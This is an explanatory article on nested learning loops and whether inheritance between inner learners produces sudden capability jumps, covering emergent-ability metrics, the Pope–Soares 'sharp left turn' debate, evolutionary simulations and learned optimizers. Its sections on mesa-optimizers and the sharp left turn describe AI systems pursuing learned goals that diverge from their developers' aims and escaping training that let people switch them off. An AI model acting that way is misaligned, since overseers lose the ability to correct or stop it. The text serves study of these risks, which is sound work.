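# Sudden capability gains when an outer search trains inner learners

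## Nested learning loops and how a sudden gain is recognized

Some machine-learning systems come from two learning processes, one running inside the other. The slow *outer loop* tries out learners and selects or adjusts them according to how well they end up performing. The *inner learners* run inside this loop, and each improves during its own run by changing its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), its memory or its momentary activations. This arrangement is usually called a *bilevel setup*. It interests people who study AI risk because of an argument, based on human evolution, that such a system should leap forward once its inner learners can pass on what they have learned. Whether this holds in real training runs depends a good deal on how "passing on" and "leap" are defined.

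### The two loops

A driving school is an everyday example of nested learning loops. Each pupil is an inner learner who takes a ten-week course and drives a little better every week. The school is the outer loop. The ten weeks are a *lifetime*, meaning one complete run from the learner's start to its evaluation by the outer loop. After the driving test, the school uses the results to change the course, perhaps by adding motorway practice or reordering the lessons. It affects the next pupil's skills only through the course, and that pupil, like all the others, starts out unable to drive.

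Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, wrote this structure down for neural networks:

h* = arg max over h of eval(optimise(θ | h))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and h for the outer settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The expression optimise(θ | h) is one lifetime, a chain of training steps that each start from the weights the previous step produced. Then eval scores the finished network, and "arg max" picks the settings whose network scores highest.

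The inner steps can optimize a different quantity from the one the outer loop scores. For example, a translation network can train on prediction error while the outer loop scores it by BLEU, a standard translation metric that gradient descent usually cannot optimize directly. The settings may also vary during a lifetime, in which case h is a whole schedule. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is one reason outer loops are slow. Every candidate h starts from the same θ, and the formula does not carry the finished weights of one lifetime into another.

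Five kinds of AI training have roughly this shape. The first uses a *learned optimizer*, a trained function that replaces a hand-designed rule, such as Adam, for updating a network's weights. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a recent one. The second, *meta-training*, trains a system across many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to learn *in context*, from examples in its input, with its weights unchanged. The third is *population-based training* (PBT), which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced. Many networks train in parallel, and weak ones copy the weights and settings of strong ones. The fourth trains agents in successive generations, as in *Artificial Generational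 Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024). In the fifth, language-model agents rewrite their own code, as in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026).

| Setup | What the outer loop does | Inner learner | One lifetime | What inner learners pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Adjusts the update rule, itself a small network | An image classifier training under that rule | 100 to 2,000 training steps | Nothing |
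| Meta-trained network | Adjusts the transformer's weights across many tasks | The transformer reading labelled examples | One sequence of examples | Nothing |
| Population-based training | Replaces weak networks with copies of strong ones and varies the settings | Each network in the population | The training between two comparisons | Weights and settings |
| Generational training | Picks the best agent as the model for the next generation | An agent in a small simulated world | One episode of several trials, or a full training run | Demonstrations |
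| Self-rewriting agents | Picks parents by performance and novelty | A coding agent revising its own program | One round of revision and testing | Code and written records |

Some systems fit this description only loosely. A network in PBT does not start afresh after each evaluation, and a self-rewriting agent edits the program that an outer loop would otherwise set for it, which makes h and θ hard to separate. Learned optimizers and meta-trained networks accumulate improvements in the outer loop, as a better update rule or better transformer weights, but each new classifier still begins untrained.

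### Inheritance and its channels

*Inheritance* happens when one inner learner passes something it learned to another. In the driving school, this would be a notebook in which one pupil tells the next about the junctions where people fail. Inheritance is easily confused with *task generalization*, which is good performance on tasks not met in training, as when a pupil who learned in a hatchback can manage a van. Researchers call both "transfer", but a system can have either without the other. The transformer of Kirsch and colleagues was meta-trained on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits and could then learn to classify pictures of clothing from examples in its input, although it had inherited nothing from an earlier learner. The game-playing networks of Jaderberg and colleagues pass on all their weights, and can do so even when the whole population trains on a single game.

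Copying weights is the most complete way to pass on what a learner has learned. The receiver becomes an exact duplicate of the sender and needs no ability to learn from others, though the two must share an architecture. *Distillation* trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, so the two can differ in size or design. With demonstrations, the newcomer sees only what its predecessor does. Cook and colleagues had to train some of their agents to learn from demonstrations. At first these agents could watch a skilled but imperfect companion, which then appeared less and less often until they had to act alone. Written records require still more of the receiver. The agents of Weng and colleagues share code changes, tool-use logs and test results, which would be useless to an agent that could not interpret them.

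### Inner learners and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduces a related set of terms. An *optimizer* is a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The *base optimizer* is the training process that produces a model, usually gradient descent. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and its *mesa-objective* is the objective it uses in its search. The mesa-objective comes from training rather than from a programmer. It correlated with good scores during training, but it may differ from the objective the programmers had in mind. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach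 doors or to reach red things, and distinguishing the two would require a maze with doors of another colour, such as blue.

Building an inner learner on purpose does not by itself make it a mesa-optimizer with a goal of its own. Gradient descent inside PBT optimizes, but people wrote it and chose its objective. Hubinger and colleagues treat learned optimizers separately, as "meta-optimization", because the assigned task is itself to optimize. Meta-trained networks are the closest case to mesa-optimizers. A network that predicts better after more examples has shown that it learns, but whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on whether it searches internally and what it searches for.

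### What counts as a jump

A *jump* is a gain far steeper than the trend before it, for a stated axis and metric. A *plateau* is a long stretch of training with almost no visible improvement. Both depend on how the results are plotted.

Whether a gain looks sudden depends partly on the axis it is plotted against. Kirsch and colleagues found that their transformer moved from memorizing tasks to a general ability to learn, and that this took at least 8,192 meta-training tasks. Each point on their curve is a separate training run, so the curve shows the effect of supplying more tasks and leaves open whether anything happened suddenly within a run. Plots against model size have the same limitation. The prediction from evolution is about a system as it runs, so the most directly relevant axes are outer steps and compute. The spacing of the axis also matters. If a score rises in a straight line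 from 0 to 100 as compute goes from 0 to 1,024 units, half of the gain falls within the last doubling, so plotting it against doublings of compute, a common choice, makes the line look like a take-off.

Other conditions may also change during a run. Weng and colleagues ran one experiment for 30 rounds and, to save money, used a cheaper language model for the first 20 and a stronger one for the last 10. Their comparison system followed a matching schedule, so the difference in final scores is still valid. However, a late steepening of the curve could be due as much to the stronger model as to anything the agents shared.

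### Jumps that come from the metric

Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, the word-pieces that a language model produces one at a time, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the rest. The whole answer is then right with probability p to the 10th power. At p = 0.50, whole-answer accuracy is about 0.001, so the model would most likely get every question wrong on a test of a hundred. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, halving the error per token at each step, whole-answer accuracy rises from about 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.60. A steady improvement per token therefore looks like a long plateau followed by a steep climb when only whole answers are scored.

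Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps are of this sort. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had defined "emergent" abilities as those absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored the same GPT-3 family answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. The larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when scored by exact accuracy, but performance improved smoothly with size when scored by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to change to correct an answer. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact accuracy.

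They also went through a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Exact string match behaves like the ten-token example. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise, so it can jump when the model crosses that threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of this effect, in which a hidden score grows gradually with scale s, as a log s + b, but the reported value switches from 0 to 1 at the single point where the score passes a cutoff.

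The 92% figure describes the metrics under which people had noticed jumps. It does not show that each of those jumps would vanish under another metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that jumps vanished only for GPT-3's arithmetic and for some tasks with LaMDA, a Google model. They wrote that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

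Some jumps still appear under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted performance on two exam-style benchmarks against pre-training loss, the model's average prediction error on its training text, and found a tipping point under accuracy and two continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), offers the best reply because it explains why both sides of the debate could find support. They trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds (different random starting points) for each model size, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with the skill and one without it. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

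To rule out a threshold effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained. They remained also in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after 80 random restarts of its last layer and further training. So a single run's jump can be real, while what changes with size is mainly the odds of getting one. (Mainly, because the successful cluster itself appeared suddenly, once the addition models had three layers.)

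That work varied model size, while Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied changes over training time, which is closer to what the prediction from evolution concerns. They tracked the probability that Pythia models, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints, gave to the correct next token in a repetition task. It stayed near zero and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a point that differed from seed to seed. Copying 16 attention patterns (which record how strongly each token draws on the others) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the skill. The jump is hard to attribute to scoring, since something identifiable inside the network had changed.

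### Single runs, averages and the control for inheritance

Averaging across runs can hide sudden gains. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, the first at step 1,000, the next at step 2,000 and so on, their average rises in ten small steps. With a hundred runs, it would look like a straight line. Averaging within one run can also hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split a smooth loss curve by training example and by direction of movement in the weights. They found abrupt gains, including one when a small model learned to carry a digit in addition. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence against jumps. One sharp curve is also weak evidence that a jump must come at that point. Testing either claim requires plotting several runs separately.

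Crediting a jump to inheritance requires a control with equal compute, since a chain of learners has usually had more training in total than any one of them. Cook and colleagues compare G generations that learn for T steps each with a single agent that learns for G × T steps. In the driving school example, this compares the tenth pupil to receive the notebook with one pupil who takes lessons for a hundred weeks. Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with a random search that used the same number of networks and steps. To isolate the effect of copying weights, they also ran a test that turned copying off but kept tuning the settings.

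Compute is harder to match with language-model agents. Weng and colleagues had both systems produce the same number of agents, but each of their agents reads the records of two parents, while those in the comparison system read the records of one, so the compute is only roughly equal. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compared two ways of having a language model propose ideas for a small-scale training problem, with the same number of ideas allowed for each. Search that built on earlier results did better than independent sampling, starting with the first round in which it had results to use.

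An advantage over such a control shows that inheritance helps, but the argument from evolution depends on inheritance producing a sudden jump. Inheritance might instead add the same modest amount in every generation. To attribute a jump to inheritance, we would need to see the curve steepen when inheritance begins, while a matched run without it stays on the old trend.

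## The argument from evolution that passing on knowledge causes a jump

The prediction that a bilevel setup must jump in capability once its inner learners pass on knowledge began as part of an argument against expecting sudden jumps in AI. Some AI safety researchers had taken the rise of humans as a sign that AI systems will also gain general ability very suddenly one day. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that humans pulled ahead for a reason peculiar to evolution. Almost everything animals learned was lost when they died, until culture began to preserve some of it. On this view, a system built like evolution would jump in capability, but AI developers have no reason to build one.

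### The sharp left turn

Pope was answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats. At the same moment, its alignment would turn out to be shallow, and the training that had made it follow its developers' aims, or allow them to switch it off, would stop working. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn". The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry also defines the term as a broad gain in capability and a failure of alignment to keep up with it.

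The evidence for both parts comes from human evolution. Humans reached the moon even though natural selection never selected them for rocket engineering. Soares points out that they put a sharp kink in the record of what animals can do on simple measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. As for alignment, selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and it worked through hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

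Soares also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Many different tasks require the same ways of thinking accurately, so almost any training tends to make a system more generally competent. Nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones its developers wanted. The argument does not require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without redesigning their brains.

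Soares mentions the objection that culture alone might explain the human lead but declines to argue the point. Pope's analysis is essentially a detailed version of that objection.

### Pope's account of the human lead

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) begins with an ordinary animal species. The members of each generation learn throughout their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection changes the mix of genes slightly, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. Here evolution is the outer loop and brains are the inner learners.

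To show how much learning is lost, Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so the brain makes about 1.26 billion updates (Pope says 1.2 billion) in the time evolution takes to make one. If culture preserved one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, about 126,000 updates' worth would survive, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

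The multiplication is right, but it treats one update to a brain as equal to one update to the gene pool. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, but many of them go into things every child learns from scratch, such as walking, which add nothing to culture. Still, the conclusion would survive large errors. Culture would lose its lead only if the surviving fraction were closer to one in a billion, or if one evolutionary update were worth about 126,000 of the brain's. So culture is plausibly much faster than genetic evolution once it is under way, though the calculation doesn't show how suddenly it started.

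Pope concludes that a bilevel process of this kind "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once each inner learner could build on its predecessor's progress, even if the learners became no cleverer at that point. Brains had been improving steadily for a long time, but the improvement mattered little until knowledge began to accumulate, because before then each brain's knowledge was lost.

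Pope argues that an AI developer would have to do three things to get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism: deliberately build an obvious inner optimizer whose training objective doesn't include human values, give it roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop, and let it run without supervision or limits. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability.

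The list leaves out passing on knowledge, although in Pope's account this sets off the jump. The conditions describe a system that wastes a large amount of learning, which passing on knowledge would put to use. Only the condition about optimization power directly concerns how fast capability would rise. The other two mostly concern whether the result would be aligned.

### How large a jump inheritance produces

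A small model, made up here for illustration, helps to test the word "necessarily". Let K be what a generation knows by the end of its life, r the share of K that the next generation takes over, and L what each generation learns by its own efforts. Then

K(next) = rK + L

Without inheritance, r is 0 and every generation ends its life knowing L. With inheritance, each generation knows more than the last, but the gains shrink and knowledge levels off at L/(1 − r), where the amount lost between generations equals the amount newly learned.

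| Share passed on (r) | Knowledge levels off at | Generations to cover half the rise from L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2L | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10L | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100L | 69 |

Turning inheritance on does produce a rise. If the outer loop had been adding very little per generation, the rise will look abrupt, especially on an evolutionary timescale, where 69 generations of 20 years last less than 1,400 years. But its size depends almost entirely on r. When pupils pass on half of what they know, the driving school's pupils can at most come to know twice as much as before, and the improvement then stops. With r at 0.01, the gain would be about 1% and nobody would notice it. Pope does say that the learners must pass on "non-trivial amounts" of knowledge, and much of the argument depends on that qualification.

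Pope's one ten-thousandth is the share of new learning that enters a lasting stock, which is a different quantity from r. The calculation assumes that the stock never decays. Culture then grows by 0.0001L per generation without limit, and takes 10,000 generations, or 200,000 years, to hold as much as one person learns in a lifetime. This is very slow compared with what an individual can do, though very fast compared with genes. If each generation loses 1% of the stock, it levels off at 0.01L and never matters much. So a leap in what people can do requires a channel that both preserves a little of everyone's learning and keeps what it already holds.

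Knowledge can appear to jump even if inheritance develops gradually. Suppose r rises linearly from 0 to 0.99 over 10,000 generations. Knowledge stands at about 2L halfway through, about 9L after nine-tenths of the time, and about 66L at the end. The ability to copy improves at a constant rate, but most of the gain comes in the last tenth because each halving of the fraction lost doubles the level that knowledge can reach. In this version, the steep rise comes when inheritance is already good, not when it begins.

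Knowledge may also make learning itself faster, as arithmetic does for a student of physics. To include this, replace L with l(1 + bK), where l is what a generation could learn with no prior knowledge and b measures how much existing knowledge helps. The model becomes

K(next) = (r + bl)K + l

and everything depends on whether r + bl is above or below 1. Below 1, knowledge still levels off, though at a higher point. At exactly 1 it grows by the same amount in each generation, and above 1 it grows exponentially. The table takes r = 0.9 and l = 1 and starts from no knowledge at all.

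| b | r + bl | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 13 | 209 | 2,610 |

These cases are hard to tell apart after ten generations, but after a hundred, one has stalled and another is more than a hundred times ahead of it. A small difference in how well learners copy, or in how much knowledge helps them learn, can therefore decide whether a system stagnates or keeps growing. Even sustained growth may not include a jump, meaning a gain far steeper than the earlier trend. Once growth settles at 5% per generation, the trend stays the same, and any sharp change in it comes when r + bl first passes 1.

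So "necessarily" is too strong. A bilevel system's capabilities will jump when inheritance begins if learners gain far more knowledge within their lifetimes than from the outer loop, if they pass on a large share of what they know, and if they start doing so quickly. Pope argued at length for the first condition. The other two are independent of it, and one would have to check them for each system.

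### Learning that speeds up evolution without inheritance

Lifetime learning can be of some use to evolution before culture arrives, although Pope's account treats it as nearly worthless until then. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) shows this with a well-known simulation of organisms that each have a small neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible wirings is useful, and all the others are equally bad, even those that are nearly correct. Each connection has a gene with three possible forms. A 1 puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? lets the organism switch it on or off during its lifetime. If the correct wiring is all 1s, an organism with even one 0 can never succeed.

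Belew (1990) repeated the simulation in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, with 1,000 organisms in each generation. At the start, half of all genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. In its lifetime, an organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its switches, stopping if it finds the right combination. Its fitness is 1 + 19(1000 − g)/1000, where g is the number of guesses it used, so an organism that succeeds almost at once is nearly 20 times as fit as one that never does. A typical organism has ten switches, which makes 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 guesses give it a fair chance if it has no 0s. Few organisms have no 0s, and Belew calculates that about two in the first generation will succeed.

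*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) summarizes Hinton and Nowlan's experiment. Successful organisms have more offspring, and by about generation 20 the 0s have vanished. The genes then stay at about 55% 1s and 45% ?s, because an organism with only a few switches left to learn sets them correctly almost at once and gains little from having the answer in its genes. Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution solve the problem with learning turned off.

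Organisms in this simulation do not pass on what they learned, so their offspring have to guess the correct switch settings again. Learning still helps because it lets selection reward partial solutions. An organism with twelve correct genes and eight switches would get no advantage from those genes if it could not learn, but because it can, it succeeds quickly and leaves descendants. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It lets a bilevel system benefit from lifetime learning even when nothing learned is inherited, as the driving school does when it keeps the course whose pupils pass soonest.

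The result is less striking if one counts guesses instead of organisms. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms make 20,000 organisms, far fewer than a million. But they may make up to 20 million guesses between them, which is more than it would take to try every wiring. Hinton and Nowlan regard this as a fair exchange, because a guess costs an animal much less than a birth does. In machine learning, where both cost compute, the comparison would need the equal-compute control that a test of inheritance also needs. (Extra organisms alone would not have rescued the version without learning. A perfect genotype that mates with an ordinary one loses its perfection in most of the offspring, so even a lucky find would not have spread.)

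Hinton and Nowlan also say that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise search without guidance. If partial solutions already increase fitness, evolution can approach the answer gradually without help.

### What happens when culture is added to the simulation

Belew then added a crude form of inheritance to the same simulation. When an organism finds the answer, its offspring guess each switch correctly with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. This raises the chance of guessing all ten switches correctly in one try from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 165.

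The population found the solution sooner but settled on a worse one. Most genes ended up as 1s without culture, but with it about 80% were still switches and only 20% were 1s, because organisms that guess well can get by with mediocre genes. Belew calls such a population an "underachiever". Adding a low rate of mutation fixed this, and the population then converged even faster than with culture alone, on a solution as good as the one found without culture.

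It also mattered who received the knowledge. When a successful organism passed its advantage to two random members of the next generation, the population did worse than when it passed it to its own offspring, because a random recipient was likely to carry a 0 and so could not benefit from better guessing. With sixteen random recipients, the population could do better than when the advantage went to offspring. In the accumulation model, r likewise depends as much on what the receiver can use as on what the sender transmits.

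Belew's experiment is the closest the early literature comes to a direct test of whether inheritance makes a bilevel system jump in capability, and it found a modest speed-up with a side effect. The test is weak because the cultural advantage is a fixed number that doesn't grow, however many earlier generations have succeeded. Anthropologists reserve the term *cumulative culture* for cases in which each generation adds to what it received, whereas Belew's organisms always receive the same hint. Belew took the underlying idea from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose "dual inheritance" theory treats genes and culture as two channels through which members of a species pass on useful information.

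### Whether culture was a missing channel

Pope's explanation works only if culture let humans pass on knowledge in a way that earlier animals could not, or barely could. A reply posted in October 2023 argued that animals already had many ways besides genes to pass information to their young, including teaching, imitation, hormones, the environment of the womb, and lasting changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. The reply interprets these "mirror neurons" as a high-capacity channel for imitation. If so much knowledge was available and animals already had the means to acquire it, why had no species done so before humans?

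The reply offers another story, in which culture is a second evolutionary process. Ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, and once each is copied more than once on average before it disappears, they begin to multiply and improve as genes do. The resulting search leads to fire, language and the division of labour. To distinguish this from Pope's story, the reply uses a hypothetical world in which reciting one particular 128-bit string gives our ancestors a large advantage. They could have had ample capacity to pass the string on for a million years, but nothing would have happened until somebody found it by chance.

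In the accumulation model, Pope's explanation is that r rises from near zero, while the alternative is that a species can cross a threshold such as r + bl = 1 with hardly any change in r. If anything, the alternative gives more reason to expect sudden jumps in AI, because a system could have good channels for inheritance for years and then cross the threshold without much warning.

One reader defended Pope by pointing out that the older channels convey little. A beaver inherits a dam but does not learn from it how to build a better one, and imitation shows how to do a thing but not why it works. The reader proposed amending the account slightly to say that inheritance of knowledge may well have existed before humans, but *repeated improvement* on it did not. This seems right and preserves the broad outline of Pope's account, but it gives up the simple prediction that the jump comes as soon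 as learners can pass anything on.

Cooperation is a further rival explanation. Houghton reran a simulation like Hinton and Nowlan's without learning. Instead, the organisms met in random groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each of the 20 traits, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of correct genes rose rapidly to about 16 out of 20 and then more slowly towards 20. Without cooperation, the population made no progress. Houghton presents this as a demonstration of a possible mechanism, not as a proof about real animals. But humans also began to cooperate more closely at some point in the same history, so we cannot tell from this one case how much of their lead came from passing on knowledge and how much from working together.

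### Whether the human case is evidence about AI

Pope also argues that if we understand what caused the human lead, and that cause is absent from AI development, then evolution has no place in forecasts of AI progress. The essay won first prize in an AI contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and this argument drew more resistance than any other part of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that human history must make us worry at least a little more about AI. If civilization had developed smoothly over millions of years, and people consciously devoted themselves to having as many descendants as possible, we would surely worry less. Since that history would have lowered our worry, the history we actually observe must raise it at least somewhat.

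Pope replied that Soares's argument works only if the human leap was likely if some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns, and unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks culture made the leap nearly certain either way, in which case the leap is not evidence for or against such a feature. Mowshowitz's alternative history would then be nearly impossible, and how we would react to it would tell us little.

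Both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on how confident one is in Pope's account of culture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives G even odds and is 80% sure that culture alone was enough to produce the leap. If it was not enough, let the chance of a leap without G be 10%. The probability of the leap without G is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, against 1 with G, so belief in G should rise from 50% to about 55%. On numbers like these, the human case is weak evidence for a sharp left turn, and nobody knows enough about the origins of culture to say that it is no evidence at all.

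Mowshowitz also objects to the three conditions. He argues that it should make no difference whether an inner optimizer is created deliberately or is obvious. He also sees no reason why it must be billions of times stronger than the outer loop, since being stronger in the areas that matter would be enough. Pope replied that Mowshowitz had mistaken the list for requirements for misalignment in general, when it was only meant to describe what it would take to repeat the *human* mechanism. That is a fair reading of the original text, but it means that the argument doesn't rule out a jump with some other cause.

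### Other routes to a fast takeoff

Pope accepts that AI capabilities could still rise very fast, and describes two ways this might happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of humans. Or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. For example, an AI might run its own rapid cycle of experiments to get better at bioengineering. Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, to be easier to study as it happens, and to improve a narrower range of abilities, and expects alignment methods to keep working throughout. The main reason is that neither route would suddenly make use of a vast amount of learning that had previously been wasted.

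Mowshowitz thinks these routes resemble the way Pope says culture works. AI systems that help train AI systems are like humans working out how to teach other humans, and AI systems that gather training data are like humans making lessons for their children. Mowshowitz also doubts that a takeoff lasting a few years should be called gradual, since industrial civilization took centuries and agriculture took millennia. Pope concedes a moderate resemblance for training data and only a slight one for AI research. He adds that a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail, in addition to rapid progress.

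In the accumulation model, AI that does AI research increases b, because it is knowledge that speeds up the acquisition of further knowledge. This can raise r + bl above 1 even without a stock of wasted learning. Pope's point that this stock is missing is a good reason to expect a smaller initial step, but a much weaker reason to expect slow growth afterwards.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposed another route to a takeoff in the comments on Pope's essay. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, went from nothing to superhuman play in days by playing against itself. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that the language models of the time could not improve their own weights in this open-ended way, and that a takeoff might begin when someone made it work. Pope replied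 that a system can teach itself only where it judges results better than it produces them. Chess and formal proof are ideal because a rule settles who won or whether the proof holds. There is no such easy test for rival scientific theories or engineering designs, so the learner could improve only about as far as its judgement allowed. Another commenter doubted that advances in self-teaching would be more sudden than advances elsewhere.

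Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and argued against the analogy as early as 2021, but still expected a sharp left turn in 2025. In the comparison Byrnes prefers, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and a human lifetime corresponds to the training run. Byrnes argues that humans can come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them without limit. In this view, the process is still running, rather than having been a one-off gain from inventing culture, and another 100,000 years of it would again bring astonishing changes. Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

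Another reader of the essay accepted Pope's explanation of the human leap but drew the opposite lesson for AI. Early humans had to build their culture, whereas an AI has most of ours in its training data. If it can make only shallow use of that material until it understands enough to judge which parts are sound and combine them, then crossing that threshold would let it use a "culture overhang" larger than anything our ancestors had. This fits Belew's finding that knowledge is wasted on receivers who cannot use it. But it is still a conjecture, and the reader based the threshold mostly on impressions of how people differ in learning.

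### Applying the conditions to other parts of AI development

Two exchanges were about whether Pope's conditions could be met outside a single developer's training run. Byrnes suggested the AI industry as a whole. Many companies start fresh training runs, often with objectives that do not include human values, and some do little checking until a run is complete. A slow outer loop selects among them, because the methods that do best on benchmarks attract imitators and money. Pope answered that this still would not cause a leap like the human one, since no company will suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than the one before it. Byrnes called this a straw man, because a better algorithm might produce a much more capable model without such an increase. Pope agreed that jumps from sources of that kind were more likely. The industry also differs from human evolution in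 that companies have always copied one another's published methods, so it never had a period without inheritance that could end.

The other exchange came later, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length in text before answering. A reader asked whether a very long chain of thought on a hard problem roughly meets Pope's conditions, with each chain as a lifetime and training as evolution. The reply was that training can respond to what the chain says as well as to whether the answer was right, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its weights from one chain to the next, including whatever it has picked up about human values, so it does not start each chain as a newborn. On that reading, the inner learners have inherited learning through the weights since the first chain, and no large amount of lost learning builds up between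 chains.

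## Learned optimizers and learned update rules

Learned optimizers are a good first test of the prediction from evolution because, in the standard setup, their inner learners pass nothing on, like animals before culture in Pope's account. Any jump in such a system needs an explanation other than transmission between inner learners. A few experiments have let something pass between inner runs, and these can be compared with the rest.

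### Training a learned optimizer

An ordinary optimizer changes a network's weights by a fixed formula. The simplest is gradient descent. It computes the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − αg(t)

The only thing to choose is the learning rate α. A learned optimizer replaces αg(t) with the output of a small neural network u:

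θ(t+1) = θ(t) − u(g(t), history; h)

As before, θ stands for the inner learner's weights and h for the outer settings, which are now the weights inside u. The history usually consists of running averages of past gradients, some over a few steps and some over many. Often u also receives the current value of the weight it is updating and the fraction of the training run completed. Most designs apply the same u to every weight separately, so one optimizer can train networks of any size. In Celo2, u has two layers of eight units each.

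To improve h, researchers pick a task, such as classifying small pictures of house numbers, and use u to train a new network on it for N steps. The outer loss L(h) is the network's average error over the run, or its error at the end. They change h slightly to lower L(h) and repeat the process many thousands of times.

The choice of outer loss can produce an apparent jump. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, trained a large learned optimizer only on the error at the end of each run. Networks trained with VeLO may stop improving or get worse for a while, and then their error drops steeply just before the end. The drop came near the end whether runs lasted 1,000 or 10,000 steps. VeLO receives the share of the run completed as an input, and its outer loss did not reward low error halfway through.

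### Why long inner runs are hard to learn from

Lowering L(h) requires knowing how it responds to small changes in h. The obvious method, called *unrolling*, is to differentiate through the entire inner run. Each step depends on h both directly and through the weights that earlier steps produced.

A made-up example with one weight shows how the derivative of the final error with respect to the learning rate can vanish or explode. Let the weight θ start at 1, let the error be θ²/2, and let h be the learning rate of plain gradient descent. The gradient is then θ, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − h. After N steps the error is (1 − h)^(2N)/2, and its derivative with respect to h is −N(1 − h)^(2N−1). After ten steps, this derivative is nearly zero if h = 0.5 but about 61 if h = 2.1, and with the larger rate it reaches about 17 billion after a hundred steps.

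Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) derive the general form of the derivative in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. It contains a product with one matrix for each inner step, and it can grow exponentially with the number of steps if these matrices tend to stretch what they multiply.

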